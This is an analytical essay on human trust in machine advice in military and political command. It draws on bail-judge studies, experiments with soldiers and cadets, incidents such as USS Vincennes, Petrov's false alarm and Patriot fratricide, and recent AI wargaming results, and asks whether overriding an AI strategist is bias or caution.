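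In Virginia, a separate risk score for sex offenders allowed judges to lengthen sentences for those at high risk, but average sentences became shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges politically. Judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than detaining someone who would not have. Stevenson and Doleac call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after an offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s.

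Elections are a more direct test because they increase public scrutiny for a known period. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the judges' decisions did not become noticeably better.

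These results suggest that leaders are blamed less for a failure after following a recommendation than after rejecting one. That would discourage leaders who want to avoid blame from overriding recommendations, even when an override is justified. The results run against the common fear that an officer will be blamed more for having trusted a machine. But the Kentucky recommendation was backed by state law. An AI strategist would probably give an officer similar protection from blame only if headquarters or the government had endorsed its use, and much less if the officer had consulted it on their own initiative.

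The model's other assumption, that some mistakes are easier to see than others, fits command well, since a failed crossing is visible and a missed chance to cross often is not. Without a machine's recommendation, a commander who feared blame would therefore lean towards waiting. Crossing could become safer for the commander's career if a machine recommended it, and riskier if the machine recommended waiting.

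### From courtrooms to strategic command

The 90 percent figure describes bail judges and does not apply to generals. The judges usually decided from a written report, with scores from a simple points system, before they had spoken to the defendant. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's private judgement may be worth more in skilled, complex work. They cite research by Li and Agha in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals provided useful information that applicants' publication records and other numbers did not.

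A strategic adviser would also differ from these algorithms in the information it uses. The bail algorithm did not use facts printed on the same report, so the better judges had something to add. A commander would have fewer such facts to add to the advice of an AI that reads the staff's reports, but may still know something that nobody has written down, such as an ally's private promise.

The greatest difference between bail judges and generals is how much anyone can learn from their records. The bail judges decided about 600 cases each, on average, under a law that defined success, and the outcome usually became known within the life of the case. Even so, the researchers could not say with confidence whether a particular judge was one of the few who beat the algorithm. A general may make a handful of comparable decisions in a career, against an enemy who adapts, and people may still disagree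 years later about whether the campaign succeeded. When a commander claims to belong to the skilled minority, the record will seldom be enough to prove or disprove it.

The method of recovering the missing outcomes is no easier to apply to war, because it needs many decision-makers, some more lenient than others, who receive similar cases by chance. Generals are not assigned wars this way. However, armed forces often make similar decisions about supplies, repairs and transport. When the machine and the staff disagree about a supply route, a headquarters could sometimes choose between them at random and record what happened. Over time, this would show whose judgement was better in such disagreements. No responsible leader would decide on an invasion at random, though, and skill at choosing supply routes may be a poor guide to skill at planning an invasion.

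## Experiments with cadets, officers and soldiers

Experiments that randomly assign soldiers or cadets to receive advice from a machine or a person have had mixed results so far. Israeli military personnel trusted a machine less than human analysts when deciding whether to approve strikes. American cadets treated machine and human advice alike when identifying aircraft and when weighing soldiers' lives against civilians' lives.

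### Approving strikes

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky ran the largest of these tests, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They closely replicated the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. Such software recommends options to a human, who decides. According to *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project description written before the results, participants would assess intelligence from either an AI or human analysts about a target, and the researchers would see which source they deferred to more.

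In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a targeting system, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The team found no automation bias, although legal scholars often assume that soldiers will approve whatever a targeting system recommends. In the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in his blog post *AI for Military Support*, the researchers call these results "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

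Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives approval rates, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size. With a sample this large, even a modest gap can be strong evidence. If each experiment had split about 1,000 people evenly between the two sources and asked each person about one strike, a gap of roughly 6 percentage points would have been statistically significant.

Slightly lower confidence in machines, constant at all stakes, could explain the larger gap in strikes with high collateral damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a soldier thinks a human analyst identifies targets correctly 90 percent of the time and a machine 85 percent. If the soldier requires at least 60 percent certainty to approve a strike that endangers no civilians and 88 percent for one that endangers many, the soldier will approve the first strike on either source's identification but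 the second only on the analyst's. Whether the lower confidence is a bias depends on whether the machine really is less reliable than the analyst.

The researchers also tested "explainable AI" features, which show users what lies behind a recommendation. According to the abstract, these features reduced aversion, while Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information "eliminated the gap". Both descriptions could fit the same data. For example, if a gap fell from 10 points to 2, with a margin of error of 6, it would have shrunk and could no longer be distinguished from zero, but it might not be zero. Without the approval rates, it is safer to conclude that the explanations narrowed the gap, possibly to zero.

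A reader commenting on Schneier's post says the added detail was three points of source data that participants saw in the second experiment. If that is right, and the first experiment had no such data, the researchers compared two separate experiments rather than randomly assigned groups, so some other difference between the experiments could explain part of the change.

Closing the gap would not necessarily improve decisions. It could close because soldiers approve more strikes when the information comes from a machine or fewer when it comes from an analyst, and either change could be good or bad depending on which targets are real. Source data would help a soldier who can check it against other reports. But explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI, according to Romeo and Conti's review of automation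 bias.

Soldiers who are averse to AI recommendations could still approve more strikes overall. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. If soldiers approved 80 percent of the human-led targets and only 40 percent of the AI targets, they would approve 80 strikes a year from the first process and about 7,300 from the second. An officer who has to judge 50 targets a day may also examine each one less carefully than a volunteer who knows researchers are watching. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

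### Identifying aircraft

The other main line of research began in 2022 with a survey experiment on the public. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States, though in China and Russia they surveyed only people in cities. They published the results in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. They then judged ten more, five easier and five harder, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some of the features partly or completely hidden.

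After each first answer, participants usually received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" on such aircraft or as still being tested. They also randomized whether the advice was right. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

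Across the full sample, people were more likely to change their answer when the adviser was well tested. Horowitz and Kahn also found that people who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, and that those who knew more relied on the machine more appropriately.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. These shares of participants changed their answer after receiving advice:

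| Adviser | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Still being tested | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The overall rates in the paper's descriptive statistics are about twice as high, at 23 percent for the public and 14 percent for cadets, so the comparisons between rows are more reliable than the rates themselves.

Neither the cadets nor the comparable members of the public responded significantly differently to the AI and the human analyst, so the experiment found neither algorithm aversion nor algorithm appreciation. How well tested the adviser was mattered to the cadets but made no detectable difference to the public group.

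The cadets' attitudes alone would not have predicted this. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points. Cadets were also more likely than the public to call AI dangerous, though they found it more exciting and saw more benefits in it.

The researchers made the advice right only half the time on a question with two possible answers, so it was no better than tossing a coin. The low rates of switching therefore do not mean that participants wasted good advice. They did not know the advice was this poor, but trusting their own eyes was the best available policy on the easier aircraft.

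### The 45 percent figure

Kahn and colleagues also examined whether the AI's advice made answers better or worse, using only the easier aircraft because participants could check their features for themselves. They report that the public followed wrong advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent, while the public rejected correct advice in 45.1 percent and the cadets in 44.4 percent. They conclude that both groups were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, and that whatever protected the cadets from following bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

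A participant can only reject advice that contradicts their first answer, and the paper describes the analysis as limited to such cases. The number of trials suggests otherwise. Advice that is right half the time on a two-answer question will contradict about half of all first answers, however skilled the participant is. The researchers should therefore have had about half as many trials as they report:

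| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier aircraft judged by all participants | 3,510 | 1,180 |
| Expected number with AI advice (4 of the 9 conditions) | 1,560 | 524 |
| Expected number in which that advice contradicted the first answer | 780 | 262 |
| Trials in the paper's analysis | 1,592 | 516 |

The last row matches the second, so the 45 percent seems to be a share of all trials with AI advice, including those where the participant and the AI already agreed.

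The paper counts 229 trials in which cadets rejected correct advice from the AI, but in about 200 of these the cadet probably already had the right answer and kept it. The AI would have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials. The cadets were right 77 percent of the time in practice, and at that rate they would have started with the right answer, and the AI would have agreed, in about 199 of the 258. They could have rejected correct advice only in the other 59 or so.

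The 45 percent figure is not a sound measure of algorithm aversion, because the analysis counts keeping a right answer as aversion. For the same reason, it does not follow that aversion was more common than automation bias. There is also no matching figure for human advice, so even an accurate version could not separate distrust of the machine from people's confidence in what they saw. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this second problem.

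The real rate can be roughly estimated. If 229 of the 258 trials with correct advice ended without a switch, the other 29 ended with one. Twenty-nine switches out of 59 wrong first answers would mean that the cadets rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted them. But if the AI had been right in ten more or ten fewer trials, the estimate would be about a third or two thirds. The same calculation gives about 80 percent for the public, which would mean that the cadets accepted good advice more readily, whereas Kahn and colleagues found no difference. However, these estimates assume that people were as accurate under time pressure as in practice, so only the trial-by-trial data can settle the question.

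The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is sounder, although the reported percentages are too low for the same reason, since they include trials in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. Using only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and accuracy in practice, Kahn and colleagues estimated error rates of 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets. The gap probably doesn't come from the cadets having fewer chances to be misled, because they were better at identifying aircraft and so more likely to start with a right answer that wrong advice could change.

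It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and West Point's teaching about AI helped, but say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public sample, yet knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in this comparison. The cadets were also all American, mostly male and more often students of science or engineering. They took the test almost three years after the public did, and ChatGPT was released in between. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets contacted completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit, so the more conscientious ones may have been more likely to take part.

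### Moral advice from a robot

Aircraft identification has a right answer, but many military decisions also involve a choice between values. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) tested whether soldiers take moral advice from a machine as readily as from a person. For three months, 62 American cadets with an average age of 19 worked in command exercises with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets, chosen at random, and a person for the other 21.

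The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they chose among five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians to the reverse. They first chose without advice. The adviser then recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant killing civilians, and the cadets chose again. Finally, the adviser recommended keeping civilian deaths as low as possible, even if more soldiers died, and the cadets chose a third time.

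After the first recommendation, 48.8 percent of the cadets with a robot adviser changed their choice, compared with 47.6 percent of those with a human adviser. The groups were so small that the true difference could be as large as about 25 points in either direction. Of the cadets who changed their choice, 18 of the 20 with a robot adviser and all 10 with a human adviser changed it again after the second recommendation.

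The researchers say nearly half of the 30 cadets made a lasting change, because their last choice differed from their first. But the first recommendation did not cause most of this change. Of all 62 cadets, 19 ended up protecting civilians more than they had at the start, and only one protected them less. The second recommendation seems to have pushed some cadets past their original position.

Robot and human advisers influenced the cadets equally, but the cadets' explanations of their choices often didn't reflect this. Several of those with a robot adviser doubted that a machine could judge right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Those with a human adviser instead disagreed with the adviser's opinion, and one called the adviser an idiot. A commander could likewise express deep distrust of an AI strategist and still let its recommendations shape decisions.

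The dilemma has no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the cadets relied on the robot too much or too little. All the cadets also received the two recommendations in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice, so some may have changed their answers because the researchers kept asking. Even so, a soldier who moves towards the most recent recommendation is easy to steer. The researchers recommend that a machine present competing values together and make the trade-offs plain. In the river case, the AI strategist would show the expected losses from crossing and from waiting side by side, instead of only recommending the plan with the fewest total deaths.

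### What senior officers want from an AI

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most of them were between 36 and 55 years old. The American armed forces draw their generals and admirals from this group, whereas cadets and junior soldiers rarely decide strategy. The survey used a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers also use to find out which features of a product people value.

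Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy, and rated their trust in the AI in each one from 1 to 5. The scenarios varied in nine features, including the AI's purpose, its precision, how much it did without human control, the number of civilian casualties and who regulated it. A computer picked a version of each feature independently and at random, so the other features should balance out when Lushenko compared the average ratings of highly precise and less precise AI. He could therefore attribute the difference to precision.

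He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Feature of the AI | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Substantial precision | 0.62 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Used to gather intelligence | 0.68 |
| Used to protect forces | 0.66 |

Raising precision from moderate to maximum increased trust by 0.11, or a little under half a point on the original scale. Officers trusted AI significantly less when it carried out strikes than when it gathered intelligence. They also trusted it more when a human kept some control, when it saved more soldiers, harmed fewer civilians or contributed more to the mission, and when international rules governed it. Lushenko did not list the AI's platform (ground, air or space) or its use by rivals among the factors that mattered.

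These officers rated even moderately precise AI above the middle of the scale, and their trust rose with the qualities that should make an AI more useful, so they did not simply distrust machines. They also gave matching answers 87 percent of the time when Lushenko repeated a scenario.

Blame may partly explain the preference for international rules. Lushenko had expected this preference partly because broad oversight could spread responsibility for unintended results, especially civilian deaths. The experiment did not test that reason, and officers may simply think a regulated system is safer.

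The study does not measure algorithm aversion, since officers never rated a human doing the same job. They also received no advice to follow or reject. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic deliberation, but the officers rated a technology on a ground, air or space platform, and several of the features, such as strikes and precision, suit a weapon better than an adviser. An officer who trusts a precise targeting system may feel differently about a machine that proposes where to open a second front.

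Lushenko cites other research with some similar findings. Macdonald and Schneider found in 2019 that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire, much as the Israeli participants preferred human analysts when many civilians were at risk. Miron and colleagues found in 2025 that senior British officers weighed a largely similar set of factors when judging AI.

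### From these samples to generals and heads of government

The war-college officers are the closest to generals, but Lushenko's study measured only how much they trusted AI. The experiments that compared a machine's advice with a human's used cadets and a broad group of military personnel. No sitting heads of government took part in any of these studies.

Age and rank could change the results in either direction. Senior officers have more experience to check a machine against, but also more confidence in their own judgement. The American national security professionals Logg and colleagues tested gave little weight to advice from any source, and generals may do the same.

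There is even less evidence about heads of government. Many have no military training and little technical knowledge, so the results from the public samples may apply to them better than those from the cadets. If Horowitz and Kahn's pattern applied to them, a leader who had learned a little about AI might rely on it too much. But leaders decide after ministers and military chiefs have argued over a plan, whereas participants in the experiment had ten seconds to decide about an aircraft on a screen. Several of those ministers and chiefs may also have their own reasons to support or oppose the machine.

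The results for lower ranks can still matter at the top because leaders seldom receive a machine's advice directly. Suppose an AI strategist recommends the river crossing, and an intelligence officer must first assess the machine's report that the far bank is undefended. If that officer discounts the machine's reports whenever many lives are at risk, as the Israeli participants seem to have done, the general may receive a weaker case for crossing or never see the plan. The general could then appear to reject the machine's advice when the officer had already done so. Conversely, Kahn and colleagues warn that if standing procedures require soldiers to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, mistakes will follow even if no individual is biased.

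These findings may also be out of date. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public in 2022 and Lushenko surveyed officers in 2023, when few people had used an AI that could plan a complicated task. Officers who now work with much more capable systems may trust them more, or may have seen them fail in ways the participants had not.

No published result from these experiments shows how a commander reacts when an adviser with a good record makes a costly mistake. The cadets at West Point learned whether their own practice answers were right, but had no record of the adviser's previous answers. The cadets advised by the robot had known it for three months, but the researchers did not test how they reacted to an error. The 2015 finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people abandon a better forecaster after seeing it err therefore remains untested in soldiers.

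Lushenko expects that leaders who adopted a machine's recommendations and then lost a war would face consequences from censure to removal from office. No participant in these experiments risked losing a command or an election, so the experiments cannot show how generals or heads of government would behave when they expect to answer for the result. Kahn and colleagues propose further tests with mid-career and senior officers, and with teams. A war game could add this accountability by giving the teams an AI with a known record, letting it fail once, and having a review board judge each commander's next decision.

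## Military incidents in which crews followed or rejected a machine

Experiments with soldiers lack the stakes of real operations. In the best-documented incidents, crews had minutes or less to decide whether an aircraft or missile was attacking them. Official inquiries, or the people involved, later explained what the machine had shown.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar to computers that track ships and aircraft. Kahn and colleagues use the case to illustrate the harm of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification. The US Department of Defense's official report, *Investigation into the Circumstances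 Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), does not support that account.

The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. An operator labelled the new track "unknown, assumed enemy". About three minutes later, the identification supervisor reported a Mode II transponder signal, which military aircraft use, with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator added that label to the large screens in the command centre.

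The signal probably came from a different aircraft. The supervisor's terminal stayed set to the area around the airfield until someone moved the setting by hand, and atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's data tapes, which investigators analysed afterwards, differ sharply from what the captain, Will Rogers, was hearing:

| | Data in Aegis | Reports to the captain |
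|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100 |
| Altitude | Steady climb, to almost 13,000 feet at launch | Rapid descent |
| Route | Inside the airway, about 3 miles from its centre | Turning into an attack position |
| Identity | "Unknown, assumed enemy", then the F-14 label that an operator added | Iranian F-14 |

Aegis therefore showed data consistent with an airliner, but it never classified the aircraft as one. Civilian aircraft use Mode III, but military aircraft can use it too, and Iranian ones sometimes did. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked.

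The crew departed most clearly from the data on altitude. A petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, eventually shouting, although his display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress who is already convinced of a threat unconsciously distorts evidence against it. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking his own display. His testimony shows trust in colleagues more than distrust of Aegis. He said the data had meant nothing to him because "I reacted to people", meaning shipmates he considered reliable.

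Rogers fired less than four minutes after he first learned of the aircraft. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. Crowe doubted that the errors mattered so much. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have been an assumed enemy that was flying towards the ship and ignoring warnings, and that even a climbing aircraft could have attacked. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

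The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, noted the aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. He considered its course, its lack of radar signals and what an F-14 could do to a ship. But the aircraft was not heading for the Sides, which was not in the gunfight.

Navy leaders had feared that the public would blame Aegis, but leaks from the inquiry blamed the sailors, as Time reported that summer. No American was officially punished. Fogarty recommended no discipline, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. Crist sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure for failing to check his information, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew it on Crowe's advice. Crowe argued that the adviser's conduct was not culpable, and that the letter could not be kept private, as intended, in such a high-profile case.

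The first judgements also rested on a false account. Crowe initially described the plane as diving and outside its air corridor, when it was climbing inside it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Stanislav Petrov and the false missile warning

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had orders to pass such warnings up the chain of command. He correctly judged the warning false. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

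Accounts differ on what he told his superiors. According to an article in the collection of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, he decided not to notify them. According to *The Man Who Saved the World*, from NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, he flagged the warning as a false alarm.

According to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, Petrov's reasons were that five missiles seemed too few for an American attack, that he did not entirely trust the newly installed system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut". The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence than it sounds, because ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon.

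Even so, the other reasons could justify a great deal of doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and that the system never missed an attack but raised a false alarm one night in 1,000. False alarms would then be a hundred times as common as attacks, so an alarm would have about a 1 percent chance of being real. If 5 percent of real attacks and 50 percent of false alarms showed so few missiles, that chance would fall to about 0.1 percent.

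This calculation supports Petrov's belief that the alarm was false, but it doesn't prove that he prevented a war. RFE/RL's claim that a report from him would probably have led to nuclear war assumes that his commanders would have believed the report, but they could have reached the same conclusion he did. The National Security Archive's article describes an earlier American alarm that radar and satellite reports showed to be false before anyone retaliated.

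Petrov told the BBC that if he had followed the machine and reported a strike, "nobody would have said a word against it". He later said that his superiors first praised him for rejecting the warning, then reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm. He said they gave him no reward because it would have drawn attention to the system's flaws. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which reprints an article from 2000, describes him as living outside Moscow on a small military pension.

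This fits the evidence from bail judges that a recommendation can protect the person who follows it. But it is one man's account of his own treatment, and a military that wanted to hide a faulty warning system had reason to keep him quiet regardless of his judgement.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as enemy missiles, killing three airmen.

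The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), as the plane began its descent, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired on the plane.

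The British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave the aircrew no warning. It also found several failures on the ground. The Patriot software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, based on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture, and they lacked the codes for a second way of identifying friendly aircraft. Training also taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

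If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. They had followed the rules of engagement, and their information gave them little reason to doubt the machine. The board's findings point mainly to the people who wrote the software criteria, the rules and the training, though an observer who knew only the outcome might attribute the crew's decision to automation bias.

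The American investigation focused more on the British plane. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the mistake to the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment. It found no negligence by the crew, and nobody was disciplined. Both investigations accepted that the equipment had failed, but each country's summary emphasized the other country's mistakes more than that country's own summary did.

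On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier, after two batteries misidentified his plane as an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers had also violated launch procedures, but that the published summary did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the plane. The public therefore did not learn what had gone wrong with the machine. A Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database likewise attributed the shootdown to operators at the two batteries. White's father, a former combat pilot, said, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible."

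The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the system's performance across the war. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of these engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. In the same month, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties, but 2 of the 11 engagements, or 18 percent. If friendly planes vastly outnumber missiles, a system that almost never mistakes a friendly plane for a missile can still be wrong in many of its recommendations to fire.

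The Board found that the largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control. More control will help only if operators have the skill and information to tell friendly planes from missiles. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports on an Army briefing that blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles for the decline of some of the skills crews needed to keep track of other aircraft.

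### The school strike in Minab

A dispute over machine and human fault also followed an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war there. Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, which killed at least 123 children (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). CNN had reported in July that military personnel ignored warnings about old data in the target database (Sgourdou, 2026, HuffPost Greece).

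Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the review was still unpublished in late September. The case is weak evidence of automation bias because, without the review, outsiders cannot tell whether staff accepted a bad AI recommendation or whether human analysts using the same old images would have chosen the same target.

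Whatever the review found, Central Command responded by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

### Why famous cases are a biased sample

These incidents are famous because of how they ended. A Patriot crew that correctly held fire on a friendly plane, or a duty officer who found a fault in a warning system on a quiet night, seldom makes the news. Famous cases therefore cannot show how often people should override machines.

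Published summaries of the Patriot record count the mistaken launches but not the times when crews held their fire, so they cannot show whether crews generally trusted the machine too much. Suppose the system wrongly classified 20 friendly planes as missiles, and crews recognised 18 of them but shot down the other two. The crews would have caught 90 percent of the machine's errors. If the system misclassified only two planes and crews shot down both, they would have caught none. The public would see two shootdowns in either case.

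Petrov's story has the same limitation. On the morning of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American radar operators reported a large group of approaching aircraft. An officer assumed they were American bombers due that morning and told the operators not to worry. Like Petrov, he had a plausible reason to dismiss a warning from a fairly new system, but he was wrong. Someone who knows only one of these cases will think too highly or too little of overriding warnings.

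The machines in these cases also detected and classified objects rather than planning strategy. They helped crews answer questions such as whether an aircraft was hostile, and the right answer emerged soon afterwards. It is seldom as clear whether a strategic plan is sound, and a commander cannot check one against a second set of instruments, as Petrov could check a missile warning.

A commander can still check the facts a plan depends on. In the river case, the commander could ask how old the images of the far bank are and whether another source confirms that the bank is undefended.

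## Whether overriding a superior AI strategist would be bias or caution

The argument that a leader who overrides a better AI strategist is biased has five steps:

1. The AI strategist has a better record than the human advisers.
2. People often abandon a better machine after seeing it make a mistake.
3. Leaders expect more blame for a failure on a machine's advice than for a failure on human advice.
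4. An override is therefore more likely to come from a recent error or from fear of blame than from a good reason.
5. The override is therefore probably a mistake.

Only the last step of the argument concerns whether the rejected plan was better, so the argument can correctly explain why leaders override the AI even if it is wrong about whether they should.

### How good the record is

Wars are rare, so an AI strategist would build most of its record in games, exercises and tests. Machines now easily beat the best human players in games with fixed rules. Stratego is a board wargame in which players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces and have to guess and bluff. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that plays far better than any human and cost a few thousand dollars to develop.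 It played a four-time world champion 20 times, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1, according to AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar result in an online strategy game, where a program beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

Military planning is closer to what an AI strategist would do. In autumn 2025, the US Air Force gave the same hypothetical problems, including planning an airstrike and protecting a disabled warship, to AI tools from six companies and to American, Canadian and British personnel. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of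 the human plans.

That gap probably overstates the machine's lead. It compares the best of six tools with all the human planners, and the tool's developers had converted the briefing documents into a form that the software could read easily. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, pointed out that many participants were working outside their normal training and under deliberate time pressure. Plans were also rated "viable" if they looked sound to evaluators, and nobody carried them out against an enemy.

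General-purpose AI models have also improved at strategic questions. In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a test based on wargames, the best model scored 60.0 for its strategies, against 80.7 for professional players and 92.3 for elite ones. In early 2026, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton gave four newer models the oral examination that the US Army War College uses to test senior officers' strategic thinking (*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, 2026). All four passed, with examiners' comments ranging from "barely passing" to "among the best students I've seen in five years." The two tests differ too much to measure the improvement, and Boyce and colleagues note that the exam does not capture all the judgement a senior officer needs.

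The US Marine Corps has scheduled a tournament from December 2026 to April 2027 in which service members fight an AI opponent in simulated battles. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that the AI adjusts its strategy during the game instead of following a script. The results should show how well an AI fights against service members, but not how well it advises them.

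### Explaining an override and judging it

The evidence that people abandon better machines after seeing them err comes mostly from civilians making forecasts, and nobody has tested it on commanders. The claim that leaders override AI for fear of blame is weaker still, because the person who overrides can also be blamed more, as radiologists were when they rejected a correct AI. Leaders who expect this are unlikely to override out of fear of blame, though they may still be overconfident.

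Both tendencies could be real without causing most overrides. Whether they do depends on how often they lead a leader to reject sound advice, compared with how often the leader finds a real flaw. Suppose a leader receives 100 recommendations, 10 of them seriously flawed, and spots and rejects 8 of the flawed ones. The table shows how this comparison changes with the share of the 90 sound recommendations that the leader also rejects.

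| Share of sound recommendations rejected | Unjustified overrides | Justified overrides | Share of overrides that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 | 8 | 82% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 8 | 64% |
| 20% | 18 | 8 | 31% |

Nobody has measured these rates for military or political leaders. The records of bail judges and hiring managers suggest that bad overrides can outnumber good ones, but they made a different kind of decision. Leaders probably reject a larger share of sound advice after a visible failure, so an override in the week after an ambush deserves more suspicion than one in a quiet month.

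The last step, which infers a bad decision from a bad motive, is the weakest. Philosophers call judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy. A commander who refuses to cross the river purely out of dislike for machines is still right if the far bank is defended, and commanders can also be wrong without being prejudiced.

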